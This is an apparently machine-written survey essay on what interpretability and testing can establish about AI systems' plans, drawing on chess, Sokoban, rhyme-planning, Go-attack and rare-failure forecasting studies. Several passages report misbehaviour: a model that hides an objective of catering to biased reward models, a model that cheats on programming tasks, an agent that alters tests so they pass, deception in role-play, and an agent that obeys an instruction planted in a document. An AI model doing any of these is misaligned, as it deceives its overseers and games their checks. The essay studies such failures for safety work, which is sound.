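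One critic tried to tell the two explanations apart with the network's other output, its estimate of who will win. A player who chooses a move after finding a forced mate should be almost sure of winning. The critic tested Leela on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with only one winning first move, and Leela chose that move slightly more than half the time. Among the problems that ended in mate, its estimated chance of winning was around 40% when it chose correctly and around 30% when it did not. It also did better on longer mates than on shorter ones, the opposite of what one would expect if it were calculating.

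One of the researchers replied that these problems were probably so hard that Leela often found the first move without finding the reason for it. The team had used the weaker network to filter out such cases. The researcher also thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength. The critic accepted that the results would fit a mixture of look-ahead and pattern recognition in which pattern recognition contributes most.

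Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead along a single line in certain positions. They reserve the word "search" for comparing several lines, which they did not test. Cruz tested alternative lines but could not say whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns. There is good evidence that Leela's choice in some hard positions depends on a future move. But nobody has found a procedure inside it for working out the consequences of any move in any position, so developers should not predict its play as if it had one.

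### Right answers that the network discards

Leela can also find the right move by looking ahead and then play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network with the logit lens, which skips the layers after a chosen point and shows which move the network would choose from the layers up to there. Among puzzles selected in much the same way as before, they found 8,648 in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. In 45.6% of these, the winning line ended in checkmate.

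The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles. Probes found the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. Cutting the weight that carries information back from the third ply still made the winning move less likely. When the researchers compared the network's estimates for the positions after each move, the winning move scored higher than the one the network had chosen in 97% of cases.

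The discarded moves were risky. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the puzzles, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers contained a learned preference for safe play. They altered the activations after layer 13 so that reducing the opponent's threats counted for less, and the network then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously missed and miss 129 it had previously solved, so the preference for safety sometimes helps.

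The network alone plays the wrong move in all 8,648 of these puzzles, so a developer who found the sacrifice in its look-ahead and expected the network to play it would have been wrong every time. The training objective did not cause these errors. When the researchers ran the search that the network learns to imitate on these puzzles, it put 93% of its weight on the winning move. The full engine also finds such moves if it has enough time to search.

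### How a Sokoban network builds a plan

A wrong push in Sokoban can be final because the player can push boxes but not pull them. A box in a corner cannot be moved, so the level is lost unless that corner is a target. A box against a wall can only slide along it, and a badly placed box may block another box's route. A player who always pushes the nearest box will often make a level unsolvable long before this becomes obvious.

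The network that Bush and colleagues studied played levels with four boxes and four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. It has three layers with an internal memory, which it updates three times before each step. The network learned from reward alone, without being given a model of what pushing a box does.

The researchers first had to guess what form a plan might take. They chose two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either could also be "never". These facts depend on the agent's later behaviour, so the researchers ran the agent through 3,000 levels and labelled the recordings afterwards. Linear probes that used only a square's 32 activations predicted these facts far better than probes that used the raw board. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected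 routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing.

The arrows also changed while the network was computing. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some levels, the network first formed a route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. The researchers also made the agent stand still for the first five steps, which gave its memory 15 extra updates. The plan decoded by the probes then predicted what the agent later did more accurately, as one would expect if the network was searching.

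To test whether the agent follows these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a longer one. They added the probes' weights to the activations to mark the short route as "never" and point the agent towards the longer one. In one set of levels the two routes were for the agent, and in another they were for a box. The table gives the share of levels that the agent then solved by the longer route.

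| Layer changed | Agent's route | Same, with random probes | Box's route | Same, with random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes varied a lot between attempts, so their averages are rough. But the difference is large in nearly every row, and the interventions would be unlikely to work this well unless the agent used the plans.

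Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and worked out how a network of the same design builds a plan. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each of which is a grid with one number for every square of the board. Inspecting them by hand, they found that 59 record routes, and they called these path channels. For example, a high number on a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. The network updates the channels with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. A plan forms roughly as follows:

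1. Some kernels respond to the picture of the board and mark the first few squares of possible routes, next to the agent, the boxes and the targets.
2. Plan-extension kernels lengthen each route a square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. The kernels that continue straight have larger weights than those that turn, so a route usually turns only when it cannot go on.
3. Walls and targets contribute negative numbers, which stop a route from running past them.
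4. If a route reaches a dead end, the extension kernels spread the negative numbers back along it. The route fades, and another can grow in its place.
5. Where two routes need different directions on the same square, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger remains.
6. Further channels pick out the direction on the agent's own square, which becomes the next action.

When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a separate set of long-term channels stores the later push until the agent has made the earlier one.

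The researchers checked several of these steps by breaking them. In one level, they made the negative numbers at a wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. In another, they cut the kernels through which two directions suppress each other, and both routes stayed active.

According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the path channels contain no measure of length, and the agent usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of that route meet first. The reward alone would not have revealed this. The agent lost 0.1 points for every step in training, so a developer might expect it to compare the lengths of routes. The researchers understood the mechanism well enough to get new behaviour out of it, which is much more than reading a plan with a probe. They used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They also multiplied the extension kernels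 by 1.4, and the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards (counting the outer walls), solved a 40 × 40 level.

How much of the network's behaviour this explains depends on the measure. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3%. The researchers could also make the agent take a different action of their choice by changing certain channels:

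| What the researchers changed | Agent took the chosen action |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action | 98.9% to 99.7% |
| Channels for box routes | 86.3% |
| Channels for agent routes | 53.2% |
| Box routes, through a linear probe | 82.5% |
| Agent routes, through a linear probe | 20.7% |

The score for agent routes is lower partly because it includes steps on which the agent was pushing a box, when those channels have no effect. The researchers could not find a meaning for 21 of the 96 channels and describe the network as only "partially" reverse-engineered. They explain how routes form and turn into actions, but none of these figures measures what share of the network's moves the explanation would predict.

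They also present the network, which has a search process and a learned way of valuing routes, as a real example of the learned optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues described in theory. The claim seems fair for Sokoban. The learned values differ from the reward, but the difference is harmless in this case.

### Planning a rhyme

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Rhyming poetry is a convenient way to test whether it prepares for later words, because the end of a line has to fit both the meaning and the rhyme.

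In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes in advance. They gave the model a line about a carrot that ended in "grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found internal activity that seemed to represent the word "rabbit" before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed this activity at that point, the model wrote a sensible line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted activity for "green" there, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme.

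In 2026, several teams looked for the same thing in models with public weights, with mixed results. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion weights. They used 1,200 couplets written by another language model. A typical first line was "She felt a sudden sense of fright", which a tested model might follow with a line ending in "night".

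In ordinary text, the researchers' probes could not predict the token eight places ahead any better than a guess based on word frequencies. In couplets, the rhyming word also came about eight tokens after the line break on average, yet probes at the line break predicted it much better. They also did better than probes at the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. The smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models showed no clear advantage, but the largest ones did.

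These probe results could mean little, because the line break comes just after "fright" and its activations may have picked up the sound of that word without anything later using it. Ma and Rui tested this by patching. They ran the model on the same line with "fear" in place of "fright", inserted the line break's activations from that run into the original run, and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". They did this for five pairs of lines, with 20 completions each. The table shows the results for four of the models when Ma and Rui replaced the activations in all layers at once.

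| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. In its early layers, the last word before the break had a strong effect on the rhyme, but from around layer 30 of 62 the line break had the stronger effect. Replacing the activations after layer 33 alone changed the rhyme in 63% of completions. Five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the line break were enough to change it in 57%.

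For the other 13 models, the rate at the line break was between 0% and 7%. Many of them had readable information about the rhyme there, but they seem to have taken that information from the rhyme word itself when they needed to rhyme. Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many weights as Gemma-3-27B, so size alone does not explain the difference. Ma and Rui do not know the explanation.

The positive result rests on only five pairs of lines, and the rate for single pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The patches also changed the sound of the rhyme, but this doesn't show that the model had already selected a word. Gemma might set only the rhyme sound at the line break, such as a rhyme with "fear", and select the word at the end of the line.

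A model that stored only the sound of the rhyme could write almost any line and then pick a word that fits. It would be stronger evidence of planning if the coming rhyme affected the words before it. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call this effect backward planning, and call the earlier appearance of information about the rhyme forward planning. They apply the same distinction to answering questions, where a model that is going to answer "elephant" may first have to write "an". They report evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights.

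That seems to contradict a study in which one of 14 models passed the test. But according to Ma and Rui, Maar and colleagues also found that most models keep the rhyme information at the last word of the first line and do not move it to the line break. The two papers seem to differ mostly in what they count as planning.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested directly how a planned rhyme affects the words before it. They altered the model's internal features for the rhyme and counted how many tokens the new line shared with the original before the two diverged. Random sampling also makes lines diverge, so they used it as a baseline. In models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion weights, altering the features changed the early words no more than sampling did. In models with 8 billion and 14 billion, it changed them more, even when the model always chose its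 most likely token.

Ma and Rui found no effect from patching at the line break in models of similar size. The results are compatible, because a negative result rules out only the location that was patched, and a model could store the rhyme elsewhere and still choose words that lead up to it.

### From one line to a task lasting days

The plans in these studies are short. Leela's look-ahead fades out around the seventh ply, and the planned rhymes are about eight tokens ahead. The Sokoban plans are the longest, with long-term channels that predict box pushes more than ten steps ahead and up to the end of the level. But the whole level is visible from the start, and nothing in it moves unless the agent moves it. An agent that spends several days on a software project can't see everything it will face when it starts.

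The researchers also had a good idea of where to look. A chess or Sokoban move belongs to a particular square, and a rhyme belongs at the end of a line. Nobody knows where in a network to look for an intention to rewrite a company's billing system, or whether it would be in one place. Patching would also be harder in that case, because it needs two situations that differ in one relevant detail, such as the word "fright" in place of "fear".

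Training the probes would also take far longer. Bush and colleagues needed recordings of their agent on 3,000 levels to label what it went on to do. Three thousand recordings of a two-day task would take more than 16 years of running time. Developers could split the recordings among many copies of the AI, but the copies would run into different errors and their plans would diverge.

The experiments on rhyme examine the computation around a single line of text. A language-model agent that works on a task for several days also keeps notes and revises them, so part of its plan is probably in text outside the network. Ma and Rui list prose, code and multi-step reasoning among the tasks they have yet to test. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan internally in a general environment.

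## What can interpretability establish about a system's strategy?

The developers of an agent that tidies a company's shared files might want to know whether it will ever delete a file without asking. They can read every number in the agent's network, but how much they learn from those numbers depends on which claims about the network they can support.

The easiest claim to support is that the network's activity contains certain information, such as whether a file has a backup. A stronger claim is that the agent's choice depends on this information, so changing the activity to indicate a backup makes the agent more likely to delete the file. The developers might go further and claim that a rule they can write down, such as "delete any file that has a backup and is more than a year old", accounts for most of the deletions. The strongest claim is that the agent never deletes a file for any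 other reason.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How far research has got |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | A probe reads it on new inputs, and does much worse on a random network | Many networks, including large language models |
| The choice depends on it | Changing the information changes the output as predicted | Particular behaviours of large language models |
| A described algorithm accounts for most choices | The description predicts choices on new inputs with few errors | Partly, for small Sokoban networks |
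| No other mechanism matters | A proof, or a check that covers every input | Not even for Sokoban |

Only the last claim would let the developers promise that the agent never deletes a file without asking. If their rule predicts 98% of deletions in tests, the other 2% may be the ones they most need to know about, such as those where the agent followed an instruction in a document.

In the interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner, one of the researchers who found look-ahead in Leela's network, told Filan that he would have been "pretty worried" about any claim concerning the mechanism if the team had only had its probe. Subtracting what the probe had found from the activations often made Leela play worse, but so did random changes. The team also had no result in which adding the probe's vectors made Leela play a different move that the researchers had chosen, although the Sokoban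 researchers did achieve this kind of control over their network. The evidence that Leela uses the information the probe found therefore comes from the separate patching experiments. In a post about the work, Jenner added that good evidence of look-ahead had been surprisingly easy to find without understanding much about Leela's algorithms.

### Reading words the model has not written

The most detailed recent evidence about large language models is in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which researchers at Anthropic published in July 2026. They wanted to find the concepts that a model could put into words at a given moment, whether or not it was about to do so. Their method, the Jacobian lens, works as follows:

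1. Take the activations h after some layer ℓ, at one token, and calculate how a tiny change in them would alter the final layer's activations at that token and all later ones.
2. Average these effects over many positions in 1,000 texts. The result is a grid of numbers, J<sub>ℓ</sub>, for that layer.
3. To read a new activation, multiply it by J<sub>ℓ</sub>, then by the grid W with which the model itself turns final activations into a score for each token in its vocabulary. Apart from some rescaling, the scores are W J<sub>ℓ</sub> h.
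4. List the tokens with the highest scores.

An activation may lead to a word in one text for reasons specific to that text. Averaging across texts leaves the activation's general tendency to make the model output the word, either immediately or later.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers swapped the activity for "spider" with that for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried similar swaps on 50 questions with an unstated middle step. The answer changed as predicted in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

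They also found a planned rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When they replaced "fight" with "light," the model ended the line with "morning light," changing the word before the rhyme as well. This is only one couplet, though, and most of the open models Ma and Rui tested showed no sign of using a rhyme stored at the line break.

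More important for developers, the lens detected an objective that a model had been trained to hide. Marks and colleagues had built the model to test whether teams of auditors could discover its objective, given either black-box access (inputs and outputs only) or white-box access (internals as well). It had been trained to treat reward models, the networks that score answers during training, as having certain biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. It catered to these biases and concealed that it was doing so. The Anthropic researchers applied the lens just as the model began to answer ordinary requests, including "What is 17 times 23?" The words "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the lens's top 25, but never did in a version of the model without the hidden objective. The older logit lens found neither word.

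The result is encouraging, but the researchers knew the objective, so they knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't know the objective would have had to notice those words among "ai", "chat", "assistant" and other words expected at the start of an answer.

In a second test, the researchers used a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. They asked it for ordinary code, such as a function that checks credit-card numbers, and the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" as the model began to answer. These words hardly appeared in a normal model, but they were already common in a version that had been trained only on documents describing such cheating, before any reinforcement learning. They may therefore partly reflect what the model associates with programming, and not a decision to cheat on the current task. To find out, a researcher would have to suppress this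 activity and see whether the code changes.

The researchers found that much routine processing happens without the activity that the lens reads, and they do not claim that every sophisticated plan must show up in it. In one experiment, a model read a passage in Spanish, and they swapped the activity for "Spanish" with that for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens might also miss a harmful habit that training had made routine.

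The lens also lists single tokens without the relations between them. Someone who read "copy", "delete" and "folder" in the file-tidying agent could not tell whether the agent was going to copy the folder and then delete the original, or delete a copy of the folder.

### Moves that nobody has computed yet

An auditor who learned that the model catered to biased scorers would still not know that it was about to add chocolate to a banana bread recipe, because that also depends on which biases the model attributes to the scorers and on what the user asks for. A planner's actions can be much harder to predict from its objective, and better interpretability tools would not necessarily solve this problem.

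A planner computes its choice from the situation it is in, so its choice in a situation that has not arisen may not be stored anywhere in the network. Even simple arithmetic works like this. When the Anthropic researchers gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. They could not have found the 42 before the model read the sum, even though the weights that would produce it were already in place.

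The chess experiments avoided this problem by using positions where the next moves were nearly settled. Jenner told Filan that his team had selected puzzles where the opponent had one clear reply. If the opponent had two good replies, Leela's next move would depend on which one the opponent chose, and the researchers would not have known which move to look for. A good planner in that position may not have chosen its next move yet, or it may have chosen one for each reply. In a task with hundreds of steps, nearly all the later actions depend in this way on events that haven't happened yet.

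Suppose that interpretability succeeds completely with a programming agent. The developers learn that its objective is to make all the tests pass, that it scores plans by how few lines they change, and that it tries the smallest edits first. They could then infer that it will alter a test instead of fixing the program whenever this takes fewer lines and it has permission to edit the tests. But they could not tell whether it will do so on a particular future task, because that depends on files nobody has written yet. Deep Blue's designers likewise knew how it chose moves, but each move depended on a position that had not yet arisen.

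The developers' findings would still be very useful. They would know to remove the agent's permission to edit tests, a precaution that works even if they can't predict any of its edits. They could also answer questions like the one about Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent, since someone who found the goal "go to red things" inside it would know which way it would turn when the doors were blue.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. Even if this is true of a planner, its strategy could still baffle everyone. Chess endgame tablebases, for example, are built by a simple method, yet their moves are baffling. If researchers found an equally simple search inside a network, they would understand how the network chooses its moves but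 might still not understand the moves themselves.

A system may also have no explicit objective to find. In his post, Jenner pointed out that Leela could search without representing the goal of winning anywhere, because its search would probably rely on many rules of thumb specific to chess. It might also follow one promising line and, if that turned out badly, fall back on a safe move without comparing the two. Researchers looking for a goal and a search method would then find a collection of heuristics and have to understand each one separately.

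Developers can also inspect the network while it works, when the plan exists. This gives them a warning rather than a long-range forecast. The lens showed "fight" several words before the model wrote it. If an agent is about to delete a folder, a warning even one step ahead would be enough, provided something reads it and can stop the agent in time.

### Two explanations that both fit

Researchers often look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces some behaviour by itself. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), perhaps the greatest challenge in this work is that different methods of analysis can produce different circuits for the same behaviour of a language model.

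A made-up chess network shows how this can happen. One part detects whether a rook can reach the h-file, and another detects whether the enemy king has no escape squares. The network sacrifices its knight if either part is active, and both are active in every puzzle the researchers use.

One team keeps only the rook detector and finds that it reproduces every sacrifice. Another does the same with the king detector. Both circuits fit all the data, but neither is right. If the king is trapped and no rook can reach the h-file, the first team will predict a quiet move, but the network will sacrifice. Removing one detector at a time doesn't help, because each looks unimportant when its removal changes nothing in the puzzles. The researchers have to remove both to see any effect.

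Something similar seems to happen in Leela. Jenner described an unpublished test on a few puzzles in which two moves led to checkmate. When his team disrupted the information about one move, Leela still evaluated the position as winning. When they disrupted the information about both, the evaluation dropped by more than the sum of the separate effects. He warned that they had never turned this into a systematic experiment.

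Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a mechanistic explanation must be falsifiable, which suggests a way to test rival explanations. Someone who knows both can look for an input where their predictions differ, such as the trapped king without a rook, and run the network on it. If the predictions match on every input that could arise, a developer who only wants predictions can use either explanation. The danger is a rival explanation that nobody has thought of. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, methods that start from a proposed algorithm and look for it in the network cannot discover an algorithm that nobody specified in advance.

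### The cost of finding a circuit

Even for a single behaviour, finding the smallest circuit can take an infeasible amount of computation. A network of 100 neurons has 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, possible subsets. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years, and language models have far more than 100 neurons.

Cleverer methods need not try every subset. But Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that for many such questions no method can be fast in every case, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that P and NP differ. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, simple networks that also form part of the larger networks behind language models. One of their questions is whether a network contains a circuit, with at most a given number of neurons, that gives the same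 output as the whole network on a given input. This problem is NP-complete, which means it belongs to a large family of problems where a fast method for one would give a fast method for all.

The answers depend on what the researcher asks and on whether the circuit must work for a few chosen inputs or all possible ones.

| What the researcher wants | On chosen inputs | On every possible input |
|---|---|---|
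| Neurons that respond to one set of examples and not to another | Fast | Unknown |
| A circuit, and one neuron that it cannot do without | Fast | Unknown |
| A circuit below a given size that reproduces the output | NP-complete | Harder still |
| A small set of neurons to patch so that the output changes to a chosen one | NP-complete | At least as hard |

The questions in this table that are easiest to answer support only the weaker claims about a network. Finding neurons that respond to a concept is fast, but it shows only that the information is present. The right-hand column lists what a developer would need for a guarantee.

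Finding the smallest circuit is hard even in a shallow network, and so is finding one close to the smallest. But a circuit with one indispensable neuron is easy to find. One can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The resulting circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular automated method also removes components one at a time and keeps those whose removal makes a difference. They think this is why such methods often return circuits with needless parts, and why these circuits may match the network on the test data but not elsewhere.

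The proofs by Adolfi and colleagues concern the worst case, so trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, though they think the experimental evidence so far is against this. Programs that solve NP-complete problems still often work well in practice, and researchers could adapt them to look for circuits on chosen inputs. Narrower questions can also be manageable. For example, if developers want to know whether removing any combination of 20 suspect neurons would change an output, a computer can check all of the roughly one million combinations. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

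### The part an explanation leaves out

An explanation can be right about a mechanism and still miss part of the behaviour. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measures this gap in one case. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write a reflection on ethical principles if somebody interrupted its work and asked for one. The model then behaved more honestly in later tests, even though nobody asked it for a reflection. Their explanation was that the training had made ethical concepts active while the model worked.

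They tested this by removing the activity for words such as "honestly" and "truth". In one test, the model had to report on the work of an agent that had failed to find a bug and made one up. On a scale from 0 for a full admission to 1 for presenting the invented bug as real, training had reduced the model's dishonesty from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the activity for the ethical words raised it to 0.22, so the explanation accounts for most of the improvement.

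In the other test, the model played professional roles with hidden instructions to deceive the user. Training reduced its deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing the ethical words raised it only to 0.23. The researchers think the rest of the improvement worked through concepts missing from their word list or changes the lens could not detect. A developer who had run only the first test would have thought the explanation almost complete.

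The concepts that the lens detects also account for at most 10% of the variation in the network's activations at any moment. Some of the rest presumably reflects grammar and other routine processing that has no bearing on strategy. However, the researchers say they can't predict, for an arbitrary task, whether the model will use the concepts that the lens detects.

### Chain of thought as a record of plans

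Developers of language-model agents can read an agent's chain of thought instead of its activations, and they can reasonably expect long plans to appear there. A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it must produce a token. To reason for longer, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. An agent that traces an error through 500 function calls, where each call determines which one to look at next, probably cannot finish the trace before producing its next token.

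Shorter reasoning can leave no trace in the text. The Anthropic researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. As it copied the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in one layer and "seven" in a later one, but neither appeared in what the model wrote. In another experiment, they asked it to choose between two options, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs, and wrote the first words of its answer so that it picked the option it liked less. The lens then often showed the word "BUT". In 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option anyway. The situation was artificial because the model had not chosen those first words, but it shows that a fluent argument can leave out an objection present inside the network.

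The text is therefore most likely to omit causes that take few steps to compute, and these can matter a great deal. An agent that compares 50 suppliers will probably have to write out much of the comparison. But it could still favour one supplier because of a bias that needs no step-by-step reasoning, then give delivery times as the reason. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly left out the real cause when it gave a mistaken account of how it adds two numbers.

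Researchers can test a chain of thought as they test activations, by changing one step, letting the agent continue from there, and seeing whether its action changes. Suppose an agent writes that a folder has a backup and then deletes the folder. If it still deletes the folder after researchers change the sentence to say "no backup", the sentence probably didn't cause the deletion. A redundant cause can complicate this test too, because the agent may have read about the backup elsewhere.

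A chain of thought also contains only the plan so far. Even an honest agent cannot list on Monday the files it will change on Thursday if that depends on what it finds on Wednesday.

A model's monitorability, the term researchers use for how much a reader can tell from its text about what it is doing, may also change from one model to the next. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than that of its earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Developers who have checked that one model's text is a good guide to its actions will have to check again for its successor.

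## What can testing establish before a system is used?

Developers who cannot work out a system's strategy from its network's activations can still run the system many times and count its failures. Suppose they run the file-tidying agent 3,000 times and it never deletes a file without asking. If the agent fails at a fixed rate p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)<sup>3000</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, the rate in the earlier example of an agent that deletes the wrong files, so statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate.

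As a rule of thumb, when a series of trials produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of trials. An agent that completes 3,000 test runs without failing could therefore still fail about once in every 1,000 uses. At that rate, a company that used the agent a million times would see about 1,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 clean runs cannot establish that.

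| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If each run takes an hour, three million runs take about 340 years in total. Developers can run many copies of the agent at once, but they would still need three million realistic folders for the copies to tidy.

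### Where the calculation breaks down

The 3,000 runs might consist of 30 runs on each of 100 folders. If the agent's behaviour depends entirely on the folder, the repeats add no information, so the developers have only 100 trials and a bound of 3%. Agents can be nearly this consistent. METR's GPT-5 agent, for example, always succeeded on about a third of the longer tasks and always failed on another third.

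The test folders may also differ from real ones, and the upper bound, though correctly calculated, applies only to folders like those tested. Suppose 1% of real folders, but none of the test folders, contain a document with an instruction such as "clear out everything below", and the agent always obeys it. The agent would then pass all 3,000 tests and fail 10,000 times in a million uses, ten times the upper bound.

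Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help with this problem. It also doesn't help when the agent's behaviour changes in response to something that happens only in use, such as a disk filling up or a message from another agent. Users also give an agent harder jobs as they learn what it can do, so tests that matched real use in January may not match it by June.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

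A test that records only whether each answer was bad wastes information. A model that refuses a dangerous request today may have had a one-in-10,000 chance of answering it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these small chances to predict failures in samples much larger than the ones they had tested. Their method works as follows:

1. For each query in a sample of, say, 1,000, estimate the probability p that the model gives the bad output.
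2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in 100,000 would reach, and convert it back into a probability.

If the line is straight, the logarithm of the worst query's probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10<sup>−4</sup>, and the worst in 1,000 has 10<sup>−2</sup>. The exponent has halved, so the worst in 10,000 should have a probability of 10<sup>−1</sup>, and the worst in 100,000 should have 10<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about one in three. A developer who tested 1,000 queries and saw nothing above a 1% chance would therefore expect real users sending 100,000 queries to find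 one that works about a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested this method on Claude models from 2024, using queries that asked how to make 19 dangerous substances. When they forecast the risk in 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

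They also forecast whether any set of standing instructions would lead a model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 when no instructions in the sample had made that answer more likely than not. The researchers caution that a model's multiple-choice answers might not reflect what it does in more open-ended situations.

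A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. The forecast is still much more informative than a sample of 900 queries with no failures, which doesn't show how close the model came to failing. But Jones and colleagues assume that later queries come from the same source as the sample, and they did not study users who adapt their queries to the model. The method is also harder to apply to agents. A computer can calculate the probability of one sentence in a single pass through the network, but developers would have to run a 500-step task many times to estimate the chance that an agent deletes a file at some point during it.

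### Go programs and opponents that look for weaknesses

The calculations so far assume that test situations are drawn at random. An opponent instead chooses the situations the system faces, and may choose the one in which it fails. The clearest example comes from Go, a board game that programs have played better than the best people for years.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a trained network with a search, and learned by playing against itself. The researchers trained a second program purely to beat it. This attacker could check what KataGo's network would do in any position, but it had no access to the weights and could make only legal moves. It won more than 97% of its games when KataGo ran at settings that made it stronger than any human player,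 and still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move.

Even amateurs could beat the program that defeated KataGo. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and human experts learned to copy its method and beat several top programs without a computer's help. KataGo's games against itself and against strong players had not revealed the weakness, because neither kind of opponent played this way.

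In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding positions from such games to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each. The second defence consisted of nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the program then trained against that attacker. The third was a Go program built around a different type of network. The table shows some of the new attackers' results. Visits measure how much KataGo searched before each move, and 512 are enough for superhuman play in the standard version.

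| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on examples | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of May 2024, with further examples | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence, first attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same program and attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| The same program, second attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
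| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

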